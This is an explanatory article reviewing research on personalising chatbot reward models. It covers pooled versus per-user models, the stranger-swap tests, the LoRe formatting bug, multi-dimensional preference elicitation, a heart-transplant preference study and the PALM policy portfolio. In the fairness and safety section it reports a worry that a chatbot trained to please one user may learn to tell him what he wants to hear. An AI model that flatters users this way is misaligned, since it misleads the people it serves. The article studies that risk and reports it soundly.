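The last filter makes AI judges look inaccurate. If five judges split three to two on a pair, their average accuracy on it is either 40% or 60%, whichever answer the person chose. Judges also split when two answers are about equally good, so the filter probably keeps some pairs where the person chose almost at random, along with pairs that reflect real differences of taste. A gain on these pairs suggests that a method helps in hard cases, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary user would benefit.

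### The case for personal models

In a June 2026 position paper, Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without disadvantaging anyone else. Giving Ben warm answers takes nothing away from Ana. The benefit should be greatest in areas like medicine, education and law, where an explanation that suits the typical annotator may not suit a patient who struggles with written English. Annotators are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so a pooled model also imposes their norms on everyone else. A chatbot that had learned Ana's taste would also save her from asking for short answers every time.

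Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30% over non-personal models on LaMP, a benchmark that includes tasks such as writing headlines or rephrasing tweets in a particular user's style. But a person's past writing shows their style directly, and a few choices between chatbot answers are much weaker evidence of what they like. The argument that people would benefit from a model adapted to their preferences is a good one, but whether comparisons can reveal those preferences is an empirical question.

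### How much room there is for improvement

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the highest accuracy that people's own consistency allows. On PRISM, Raj's pooled model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 people who were not in its training data. A smaller version of the same model scored about three percentage points lower, so a better pooled model can close part of the gap without any personal information.

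The upper limit on accuracy is harder to determine. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated their choices agreed with themselves 68% of the time. This could happen if they picked their favourite 80% of the time on every pair, in which case a model that knew every favourite would be right 80% of the time. But it could also happen if they always made the same choice on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. The same model would then be right only 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5).

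So the best possible accuracy for those ten people is between 68% and 80%, before allowing for the small sample. If PRISM's participants are similar, a perfect model would beat Raj's by 4 to 16 percentage points.

A model shared by all users can predict many individual choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes one that scores answers on 12 features, such as their quality and how relevant their use of personal facts is, and gives these features the same weights for everyone. It receives facts about each user but doesn't learn that user's taste from their choices. On 291 pairs where people had strongly preferred one answer, it predicted 72.8% of the choices of people outside its training data, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge.

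On some tasks, personalisation has little room to improve predictions. Dong and colleagues studied five annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and nearly every method they tried performed about equally well.

### Ana's fit against a stranger's

When a personal model beats an off-the-shelf reward model, it may simply have learned what most people in the dataset like. Eldagla and colleagues designed a method in November 2026 that separates this from individual taste. Like the other factorised models, theirs gives each user a weight vector over shared basis rewards, but it splits the vector in two:

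Ana's weights = weights shared by everyone + Ana's deviation

Setting all the deviations to zero leaves a single model for the whole population. The researchers could therefore compare predictions of Ana's hidden choices from four sources: an off-the-shelf reward model, the shared weights, her own fit, and the fit of another user chosen at random. If her own fit predicts her choices no better than the other user's fit does, it contains nothing useful that is specific to her.

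On Community Alignment, the off-the-shelf model scored 64.0% and the full method about 67.0%. All of the improvement came from the shared weights. Users' individual deviations from those weights changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own fit predicted their choices about as well as another user's fit did.

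The researchers checked several ways their method might have suppressed a real effect. A penalty keeps the deviations small, so they varied it and then removed it, but the deviations still didn't improve predictions. They also didn't improve predictions for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons each, or for the 37 with at least 250.

They also tested the methods' intended use, which is adapting to a new user from a few choices. For 60 new users, the shared weights alone scored 66.6%. Adapting to five of each user's comparisons lowered this to 65.4%, and adapting to 50 gave 66.1%. The differences are small and uncertain, but adapting never did better than using the shared weights alone.

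On the real data, a model fitted to a user's own choices predicted them about as well as a model fitted to a stranger's. This could mean that the method can't find individual taste even when it exists. To check, the researchers created 60 artificial users with known tastes, who disagreed so much that one shared direction predicted only 52% of their choices. A model fitted to a user's own choices predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, it beat a stranger's model by 40 percentage points.

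These artificial users had about 240 comparisons each and never made mistakes, which made the task easier. A second control used PRISM's own answers and only 15 comparisons per user. The researchers altered the numerical representations of the answers to plant a preference, which they reversed for half the users. Planting this preference raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal some kinds of individual taste.

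### Brackets in the rejected answers

The study also explains why LoRe, the reward factorisation method of Bose and colleagues, had seemed to work much better. The released code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks. A model could get about 98% of the comparisons right by detecting the brackets. Testing on comparisons left out of fitting didn't expose the problem, because their rejected answers had brackets too.

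With both answers in the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf model. Eldagla and colleagues report that Bose and colleagues confirmed privately that the bug had affected the published figures. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe had memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only about 61% of the hidden ones.

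### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues say they haven't ruled out individual preferences. The preference they planted in PRISM was strong, because it was half as large as the typical difference between two answers and lay entirely along one of 4,096 dimensions. If the typical difference were spread evenly over the dimensions, each would account for only about a sixty-fourth of its length. Real tastes may be much weaker, and they surely don't divide people into two exactly opposite camps.

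The method also relies on representations from a reward model trained on general quality. These may have lost much of the information that distinguishes a blunt answer from a warm one. The method gives each person one fixed direction, so it would not capture the preferences of a user who likes short answers about work and long ones about history. Even on artificial data, it matched only about half the users to the preference built into their data.

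Averages can also hide a benefit to a few people. If 4 of the 200 users had gained ten points each and the rest nothing, the average would have risen by 0.2 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty. That uncertainty reflects differences between fits, not the chance that the 200 users were unusual. The study does make it unlikely that this kind of model gives most users a gain of several points on these datasets.

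In September 2026, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reported another experiment that swapped users' fits. It used a benchmark in which a chatbot explains why a product or place would suit a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google. Six personal reward methods, including LoRe, each chose one of 64 drafts. The researchers then replaced each user's fitted parameters or past examples with another user's. For every trained method, the swap changed the score by at most 0.0008, while the best methods scored about 0.07 higher on the Amazon data than a method that chose almost at random.

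The score measures how much a draft's wording overlaps with what the user wrote, and nobody chose between the drafts. Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation other than weak preferences. The chatbot had each user's profile when it wrote the drafts, so all 64 were already personalised, and the reward model only had to find the best-written match. A developer who puts what is known about Ana in the prompt may therefore gain little from adding a personal reward model.

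### The gains on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues report that SynthesizeMe, which gives an AI judge a written persona and some of the user's past choices, beats the best alternative prompting method by up to 4.4 points on the Arena data and 3.4 on PRISM. But an ordinary pooled reward model did far better than any of the judges and also beat three existing personal reward models. Adding personas to the pooled model helped slightly in three of six tests, and chance could explain those gains.

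The pooled model had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the unfiltered datasets, with tens of thousands of comparisons. The result shows the value of having a lot of other people's data, but doesn't prove that personal data is worthless. With the largest judge, accuracy on the Arena data rose by about 0.8 points for each extra comparison a user supplied.

The personas were only loosely tied to their owners. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its owner's statement. With the largest model, 56% did, compared with 46 to 47% when personas were paired with a random user's statement. This suggests that many of the personas would fit almost anyone.

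*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for personalisation. Its judge writes its own personas and scoring criteria. The table shows the paper's results for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Arena part | PRISM part |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with no personal information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
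| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The standard errors are about 2 points for the Arena part and mostly between 0.5 and 1 for PRISM, so P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model is probably real. It is less clear that personalisation caused the lead, because P-GenRM also learns to reason before it scores, starting from examples a stronger model wrote, and the pooled model has no such training. The last row also averages 16 scores based on the user's own history with 8 based on similar users' histories, and averaging makes most noisy judges more accurate.

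When P-GenRM used only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on the Arena part and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. This comparison is close to the stranger test and bears more directly on whose taste the model has learned than the other results do. Here, a person's own history did matter. Part of the fall may come from lost context, since Ana's past questions are more likely than a stranger's to be about the same topic as her new one. Still, this is the best evidence so far that past choices hold personal information that a fixed weight vector misses.

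Asking users what they want may capture much of the gain from personalisation. On a sample of the PRISM dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge with no information about the user predicted users' choices correctly 62.4% of the time. Accuracy was 64.0% when the judge first inferred a persona, and 64.2% when it read the user's own statement of how a chatbot should answer.

### A benchmark without users' choices

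*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a different test despite the similar name, uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of things that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model is counted as right if it gives the first answer the higher score, but no user ever chose between the two answers.

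The best general model reached 75.9% in its best subject area, which is surprisingly high because the models in this comparison saw neither the user's history nor the list. Ma and colleagues present the score as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation, but they also suggest that some of what users want is what everybody wants. Their human raters gave higher marks for general quality to the answers that covered the list. On questions about society, those answers averaged 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, while the other answers averaged 4.30. A model could therefore get many pairs right without knowing anything about the user.

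Five reward models, four of them personal, were trained on the Arena part of PersonalRewardBench. They scored between 49% and 68%, mostly below general models of similar size. The test suited them badly because it supplies only one question per user and no past comparisons. Adding users' raw histories to the prompt made reward models less accurate. When a second model turned each history into a predicted list of what the user wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above its level without histories.

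Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark is better than PersonalRewardBench at predicting which reward models will produce good chatbots. They trained a chatbot with each reward model, and the rank correlation between benchmark scores and chatbot performance was 0.37 for their benchmark, compared with 0.14 or less for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench. With only six reward models to rank, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

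### Do people rank chatbots differently?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users in their dataset who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each ranking with the one based on everybody's votes. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings from the same votes. Gârbacea et al. conclude that most people's preferences are not much like the public leaderboard.

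The small number of votes per person could explain much of this. Suppose all 115 people had identical tastes, and a chatbot one standard deviation above average beat an average chatbot two-thirds of the time. The users asked an average of 59 different questions each. If 59 votes are spread over 20 chatbots, each chatbot takes part in about six comparisons. By a rough calculation, a ranking fitted to so few votes would have a correlation of at most about 0.6 with the true order. With 25 votes, the correlation would be below 0.5. An average of 0.43 is therefore about what one would expect even if everyone had the same tastes.

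Neither this explanation nor different tastes can account for a figure as low as 0.04. If people's preferences had nothing to do with the overall ranking, the Elo ratings would show no correlation either, since they come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. A more likely cause is how the model handles sparse data. A chatbot that has won its only comparison has no finite Bradley-Terry score, so it can end up at the top of the ranking, whereas its Elo rating barely moves from the starting value. The chatbots with the least evidence then take the most extreme places. This seems unlikely to remove nearly all the agreement, so something else in the fitting may also contribute.

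One could test whether people's votes differ by more than chance by splitting each person's votes in half and checking whether the halves agree with each other more than with everyone else's votes. Higher agreement could still reflect the questions people ask rather than their taste in answers, because users choose their own questions, and one chatbot may be better at code and another at stories.

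### Fairness and safety

Personal models work when users disagree enough. Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on the Reddit summaries and on two synthetic datasets, one of which used eight existing reward models as its users. On the synthetic data, a separate reward model for each user was hard to beat, although a method that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6%. But each simulated user supplied far more comparisons than a real person would and made no mistakes.

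The averages hid differences in who benefited. One of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices poorly, a separate model predicted them well, and the method with the best average accuracy fell in between. Sharing information across users helps most people, but it can pull predictions for an unusual person towards the majority. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by sorting PRISM's users into 50 groups. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% between groups, but its average over groups was almost the same as its average over all comparisons, so it wasn't noticeably more accurate for larger groups.

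Further training on individual users' choices can also weaken a reward model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues tried this with a model that was good at judging safety and reasoning. On the two synthetic datasets, it became better at predicting users' choices but up to 20% worse on standard tests of safety and reasoning. In one of these datasets, the users differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted, so a model can become worse at recognising unsafe answers even if no user has asked for them.

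There was little damage with the Reddit summaries, the only human data in the study, but there was also little to personalise. The tests also measured how reward models rank answers, not how a finished chatbot behaves. Ryan and colleagues worry about a subtler harm, that a chatbot trained to please Ben in particular may learn to tell him what he wants to hear. Gârbacea proposes keeping the same safety limits for everyone and personalising only within them. Ben's liking for warmth could then change the tone of a medical warning but couldn't remove it.

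## Asking users about several dimensions

Developers learn little about Ana's taste from a dozen overall picks, partly because each pick combines everything she noticed about two answers into a single choice. They can learn more from a comparison by asking about separate dimensions, such as length, tone and accuracy, but they then have to work out how much each dimension matters to her.

### What one pick hides

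When Ana picks the short, blunt answer about the lost job, she may like bluntness, or she may be putting up with it to avoid reading four paragraphs. Suppose a developer also asks her which answer has the better length and which has the better tone, and she chooses the blunt answer for length and the warm one for tone. Ben, who picked the warm answer overall, might answer both questions the same way. He and Ana would then agree about which length and tone are better and disagree only about which matters more. Both would probably prefer a short, warm answer to either of the originals, but the developer couldn't tell this from their overall picks.

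The overall pick is still useful because it shows that the difference in length matters more to Ana than the difference in tone, and that the reverse is true for Ben.

The wording of a question also determines whether it measures a quality of the answers or Ana's taste. Someone who finds warmth irritating would choose one answer when asked "Which answer is warmer?" and a different one when asked "Which tone do you prefer?" A stranger or a language model could answer the first question in Ana's place.

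Developers can ask about dimensions in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| What the user supplies | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A rating per dimension | The warm answer gets 2 out of 5 for length and 5 for tone | How many points of tone make up for a point of length |
| A choice per dimension | Blunt is better for length, warm for tone | How large the differences are |
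| Stated weights | Length matters 80 out of 100, tone 60 | How long is too long |
| A questionnaire | Her favourite of four answers to each of 50 set questions | Why she picked it |
| Free text | "Keep it short" | What she thinks about anything she didn't mention |

In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the dimensions separate until training. For each dimension, they record the share of preference each candidate answer receives, then average these shares using a weight for each dimension. If the blunt answer gets 90% on length and 20% on tone, and Ana gives length a weight of 0.8 and tone 0.2, the answer's target is 76%, whereas it would have been 100% if she had simply picked that answer.

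The researchers write that developers can change the weights later without retraining. But the policy in the paper's loss doesn't take the weights as an input, so training on randomly varied weights has the same effect as training on their average. To serve both Ana and Ben with one policy, a developer would have to put the weights in the prompt. The method beat DPO by 1 to 5 points on average across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, none of which measures individual preferences.

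### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Judging every dimension of every pair would be tedious for users. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore use a language model to score the dimensions and ask the user only which of each pair they prefer overall. Their method, MPG-DPO, uses the scores to avoid questions that the user's earlier choices have already settled.

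For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers. A simple regression predicts each answer's scores for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. The method then finds all the weight vectors consistent with the user's past picks, and discards any answer that another confidently beats under every one of those vectors. From the remaining answers, it chooses the pair on which the vectors disagree most.

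For example, suppose brevity and warmth are the only dimensions and their weights add up to 1. Ana's three earlier picks are then consistent with any weight on brevity from 0.5 to 1. Checking the two extremes is enough.

| First answer compared with the second | Utility gap if only brevity counts | Utility gap with equal weights | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points briefer, 1 point colder | +2 | +0.5 | No, the first is better either way |
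| 1 point briefer, 3 points colder | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| 3 points briefer, 4 points colder | +3 | −0.5 | Less so |

For each pair whose gaps have opposite signs, the method takes the smaller of the gaps' absolute values, then asks about the pair where this value is largest. The value is 1 for the second pair and 0.5 for the third. Unlike PReF's rule, this one avoids pairs where her earlier picks already make the choice clear.

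After the user picks an answer, the scoring model rates both answers, and the difference between their scores narrows the set of possible weights. The policy then takes an ordinary DPO step. To guard against mistaken picks, the method ignores any pick that contradicts every remaining weight vector by more than a set margin. A mistaken pick that passes this check can still rule out the right weights.

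Zhang and colleagues compared MPG-DPO with other methods of choosing pairs, giving each method the same number of picks. The table shows win rates for one of the three language models they trained.

| Method | How it chooses the pair | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Takes two fresh answers | 59.0% | 54.7% |
| XPO | Encourages the policy to explore unusual answers | 59.1% | 54.7% |
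| APL | Selects informative pairs without using the five scores | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| APL+MD | Adds uncertainty about the five scores | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| APL+MD-Scalar | Fits Bradley-Terry weights to the five scores and asks what would reveal most about them | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| MPG-DPO | Looks for disagreement among the possible weights | 60.7% | 56.0% |

MPG-DPO consistently beat the best of the main baselines on these two benchmarks across the three models, but only by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Replacing the scoring model with a stronger one raised the Arena-Hard figure from 56.0% to 58.1%, so accurate scores may matter more than how the pairs are chosen.

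The study used language models in place of people. Kimi-K3 made the picks and also wrote the scoring instructions for the five dimensions, so the instructions probably suited its preferences unusually well. To test personalisation, three other language models simulated the user in turn. The gain over the best baseline ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points. Real users might disagree about dimensions that the study did not score.

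### Finding the dimensions in a questionnaire

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the dimensions. Every user fills in the same questionnaire, picking a favourite from several answers to each question. GPT-4o is given the questions and answers, but not the users' picks, and suggests 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour. A smaller language model then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on every feature. The possible scores are averaged by probability, so an answer with a 40% probability of a 3 and a 60% probability of a 4 gets 3.6.

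FaST then only has to learn one weight per feature for Ana. It fits these weights to her picks using Luce's extension of the Bradley-Terry model to sets of more than two options. This resembles reward factorisation with learned basis rewards, except that every feature has a name from the start and FaST needs no picks from other users.

The researchers tested FaST on two datasets. In one, eight simulated users chose among four explanations for each of 100 questions. In the other, ten characters from a fantasy game chose among three actions in each of 129 situations. The researchers used about half of each questionnaire for fitting.

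| Method | Explanations | Game actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Language model shown the user's picks | 37.5% | 45.5% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 72.0% | 63.9% |
| FaST | 75.3% | 69.4% |

On the explanations, FaST was almost as accurate with 16 of a user's picks as with 50. It fitted the weights for all eight users in about seven seconds on a CPU, while training the separate reward models took about 50 minutes on a GPU. FaST's advantage was smaller once the researchers trained policies. An AI judge preferred the best FaST policies to an unpersonalised one about 77% of the time, compared with 75% for policies trained with DPO directly on each user's picks.

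GPT-4o also wrote the answers and made the choices. The eight users in the explanations dataset covered every combination of three simple tastes: childlike or expert, concise or detailed, and funny or impersonal. Features that describe such users are much easier to find than what Ana cares about, and Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be richer.

### Letting users correct the inferences

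Named dimensions let a user see what the model has inferred and object to it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. A language model first listed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, grouped the reasons into ten dimensions, and compared the options on each. The researchers then found the direction in the options' numerical representations that best matched each dimension.

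Each participant made 20 choices. One group only made choices. For a second group, the system followed each choice with three statements about what it seemed to show, for example that the person loves emotional depth, and the person kept or removed each one. A third group could change "love" to "like", "indifferent", "aren't into" or "prefer to skip". These corrections moved the fitted weights closer to what people had said about themselves.

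| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The figures are changes in accuracy on choices left out of the fitting. The last two rows show gains over named dimensions alone. The first row compares the named dimensions with random directions, which are a weak baseline. Compared with ten unnamed directions chosen to capture as much of the variation between options as possible, the named dimensions, which describe tastes in words, did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films.

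Keep-or-remove feedback didn't improve predictions about films, but people clearly preferred descriptions of their taste that incorporated this feedback. Ana's approval of a description of herself doesn't prove that it predicts her choices. She may reject a true statement because it is unflattering, or keep a vague one because it sounds right.

Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run the experiment on chatbot answers, but they did extract 15 dimensions, including conciseness and emotional resonance, from a set of them. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. Chatbot answers may differ in more ways than ten or fifteen labels can cover.

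A chatbot could also ask users to describe their tastes in their own words. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask about films, moving from broad questions to specific ones. They deleted information from complete written profiles one piece at a time, starting with the most specific, and trained the model to ask the question that would recover each piece. This helped the model reconstruct profiles, but another language model played the user and could look up every answer, whereas a real user like Ana may not know that she dislikes long answers until she sees one.

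### Weighing six outcomes of a transplant policy

The best test of a weighted sum on real people comes from medicine. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare possible results of a policy for allocating donor hearts. Each option listed six outcomes:

- life years gained per donor heart
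- the one-year survival rate of patients still waiting for a transplant
- the share of waiting patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels

In one pair, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. People could also say a pair was too close to decide.

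Officials in the United States have instead asked people which of two patient attributes matters more, all else being equal. The researchers object that this asks the public to design the allocation rule instead of saying what it should achieve. Such questions also don't measure how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. Survival surely matters more than travel distance, but that doesn't settle whether one extra survivor is worth a million miles of travel.

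The study's algorithm chose each pair to narrow down a person's six weights. The 26 participants, from academic communities, needed an average of 40 comparisons, with a range of 17 to 74. Each participant then judged ten new random pairs. The fitted weights predicted 80.0% of these choices, excluding pairs that participants called too close.

Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models each person's explanations and earlier choices, to see whether the models could capture something a weighted sum misses.

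| Predictor | Accuracy for the 13 participants |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 82.3% |
| Language models with choices and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language models also given the fitted weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Weighted sum for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The weighted sum did best, but it beat the best language model by only four of 130 choices. Six numbers can therefore predict a person's choices about as well as a language model that has read their reasons, and perhaps better, but this doesn't show that people think in weighted sums. Many of the weighted sum's errors were on pairs to which it gave nearly equal utilities, where a person's slips can't be distinguished from small departures from a weighted sum.

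Zilberstein and colleagues averaged everyone's weights and trained an allocation policy on the result. In simulation, the policy achieved 95% of the highest attainable utility under the averaged weights, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A personal chatbot would instead keep each user's weights separate, or use them to choose among policies prepared for different weights.

### Whether the dimensions are right, and separate

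In the transplant study, experts chose six outcomes that anyone can count, but nobody has such a list for chatbot answers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (*From Feelings to Metrics*, 2026) asked 51 mostly technical people how they judge chatbots' output. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with their own way of working (41%). A shared scoring model can't measure this fit from the text alone, because the same answer may suit Ana's work but not Ben's.

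PRISM allows a larger test because its participants said how important various qualities were to them before they rated any answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared seven of these stated priorities with 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings. With other measured features held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher out of 100.

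People who said a quality was important gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants thought were good at it. But they didn't detectably favour answers that scored higher on a text measure meant to capture that quality, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. A developer who multiplies stated weights by automatic scores may therefore be combining largely unrelated numbers. The stated weights were also close together, with averages between 87 and 90 out of 100 for helpfulness, factual accuracy and good writing.

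Participants' own written comments about length were more informative. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations put less weight on length in later ones. Still, no personal information that Chen and colleagues tried, including stated priorities and past ratings, improved predictions of hidden choices by more than 0.13 percentage points, whereas a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

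People also find it hard to judge dimensions separately. PRISM's participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. If Ben gives the long answer a high mark for accuracy because it looks thorough, a weighted sum will count its length as accuracy. The participants could still tell qualities apart to some extent, because their priorities predicted their ratings of chatbots even after the researchers removed the effect of each chatbot's general reputation for quality.

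### When a weighted sum fails

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one quality can always make up for a lack of another, at a constant rate. But suppose that when Ben asks about medicine, an answer that scores below 6 out of 10 for accuracy is useless to him, and among answers that score at least 6 he prefers the warmest.

| Ben's choice | What it implies about the weights |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 6, warmth 5 over accuracy 5, warmth 9 | A point of accuracy is worth more than 4 points of warmth |
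| Accuracy 6, warmth 7 over accuracy 9, warmth 6 | A point of warmth is worth more than 3 points of accuracy |

No positive weights satisfy both conditions, however carefully Ben judges each dimension. With a weight of −1 on each dimension, the model predicts both choices correctly, but these weights imply that Ben wants cold, inaccurate answers. More comparisons would correct that error, but no weights would then fit all his choices. Yet his preferences are consistent, and the Bradley-Terry model could represent their order if each answer had its own score.

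Adding a dimension for "accurate enough" solves the problem. If passing the threshold is worth 100 points and each point of warmth is worth 1, the sums match both choices. Itzhak and colleagues built a similar rule into their comparisons of programming answers. If only one answer passes the tests, it wins, and the user's weights for qualities such as clarity and tone count only when both pass or both fail. However, the developer has to know that there is a threshold and where it is, and it may be different for Ana and Ben.

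Dropping the weighted sum altogether isn't practical either. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if the only constraint on utilities is that improving an outcome never makes a person worse off, finding the best option for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Utilities therefore need some simple structure, and a weighted sum with a few thresholds is a reasonable place to start.

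### Whether the extra effort pays

If asking about dimensions doubles the time each comparison takes, it saves time only if it cuts the number of comparisons by more than half. The increase in time per comparison can easily be larger. When Itzhak and colleagues checked AI judges, six graduate students compared pairs of programming answers on seven dimensions, from the viewpoint of an invented user. Twelve pairs took them about an hour, or about five minutes per pair, even though the researchers had selected easier pairs.

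Reacting to a few statements is quicker. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the median session, including practice and the final questions, took 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films. The feedback helped most when people had made only a few choices, and the gap between groups closed as they made more. That suits new users, who might correct some statements in the first few minutes and never see them again. But every group made 20 choices, so the experiments don't show whether the people who gave feedback would have done better to spend that time making more choices.

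MPG-DPO and FaST avoid most of the extra work by having a language model score the dimensions, so the user only picks answers. Even so, 16 picks from sets of four explanations is a lot of reading for someone who wanted help with a rejected job application. In the transplant study, volunteers who gave up did so after about eight comparisons on average, long before the algorithm usually produced an answer. Asking Ana whether she would like shorter answers takes a few seconds, and length was the feature that mattered most in PRISM's ratings.

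## Letting users choose among ready-made policies

Ana can say in seconds that she would like shorter answers, but a developer still has to turn her reply into a policy. An alternative is to build a few policies in advance and let each user try them and keep one. The developer then doesn't have to estimate Ana's utility. If she keeps the blunt policy, it doesn't matter whether her preferences form a cycle or whether she assigns a number to each answer. The difficulty is that the provider must choose which policies to offer before knowing who the users will be. Researchers use the term *portfolio* for a small set of policies meant to include a good one for every user.

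### How PALM picks the policies

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proposes PALM, an algorithm for building a portfolio of policies. It starts with a reward model for each of several qualities, such as brevity or warmth, and represents a user's taste as a vector of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A policy's value to that user is the weighted sum of its average scores from the reward models, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A policy trained for one weight vector is often nearly the best for similar vectors too, so a few policies may be enough even though there are infinitely many vectors.

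PALM begins with a grid, a finite set of weight vectors used to approximate all the others. An evenly spaced grid is too coarse for small weights. With steps of 0.1, the nearest points to a user who puts 95% on brevity and 5% on warmth either double the weight on warmth or drop it altogether. Making each step a fixed percentage of the weight avoids this, but requires more and more points as the weight approaches zero. PALM limits the number of points by setting a small minimum for nonzero weights. It gives one quality a weight of 1, lets each of the others be either zero or a value from a series that rises by a fixed percentage from that minimum, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

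If the smallest nonzero value is 1/8 and each value after it is double the last, a coarser step than PALM would use, the possible values are 0, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. With two qualities, these give nine weight vectors, in which brevity's share is 100%, 89%, 80%, 67%, 50%, 33%, 20%, 11% or 0%. With three qualities, they give 61 vectors.

Training a policy for every point on the grid would take a lot of computation, so PALM trains one policy at a time and skips any point that the existing policies already serve well enough. Checking this takes little computation, because it only requires reweighting the policies' average scores. The best possible value at that point is unknown without more training, but PALM can calculate an upper bound. As the weights shift from brevity to warmth, the value of any one policy changes along a straight line. The best possible value at each point is the height of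 the highest line there, so between two points where PALM already has the best value, it never rises above the straight line joining them.

Here is an invented example, without the penalty.

| Policy trained for | Average brevity | Average warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity only | 10 | 4 |
| Warmth only | 3 | 9 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 |

After training the first two policies, PALM checks a user with equal weights. The ceiling is 9.5, halfway between 10 and 9, but the better of the two policies gives this user only 7, or 74% of the ceiling. If the search allows a shortfall of 10%, PALM must train the third policy. For a user who puts 80% on brevity, the ceiling is now 9.2 and the brevity policy gives 8.8, or 96%, so PALM doesn't need to train another. The remaining points are also within the allowed shortfall, so three policies serve all nine.

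Finally, PALM removes policies that the others make redundant. This step can allow a larger shortfall than the search does. If it allows 15%, the equal-weights policy is good enough even for someone who cares only about warmth, because they still get 8 instead of 9. PALM can then drop the warmth policy and keep the other two.

### The guarantee, and how many policies it takes

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio contains a nearly best policy for every weight vector, including those between grid points. The provider chooses two settings, μ for relative error and α for the smallest weight above zero on the grid. If each training run finds the best policy for its weights, every user has a policy for which

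value ≥ (1 − 2μ) × best possible value − (3dαR + 2μF)

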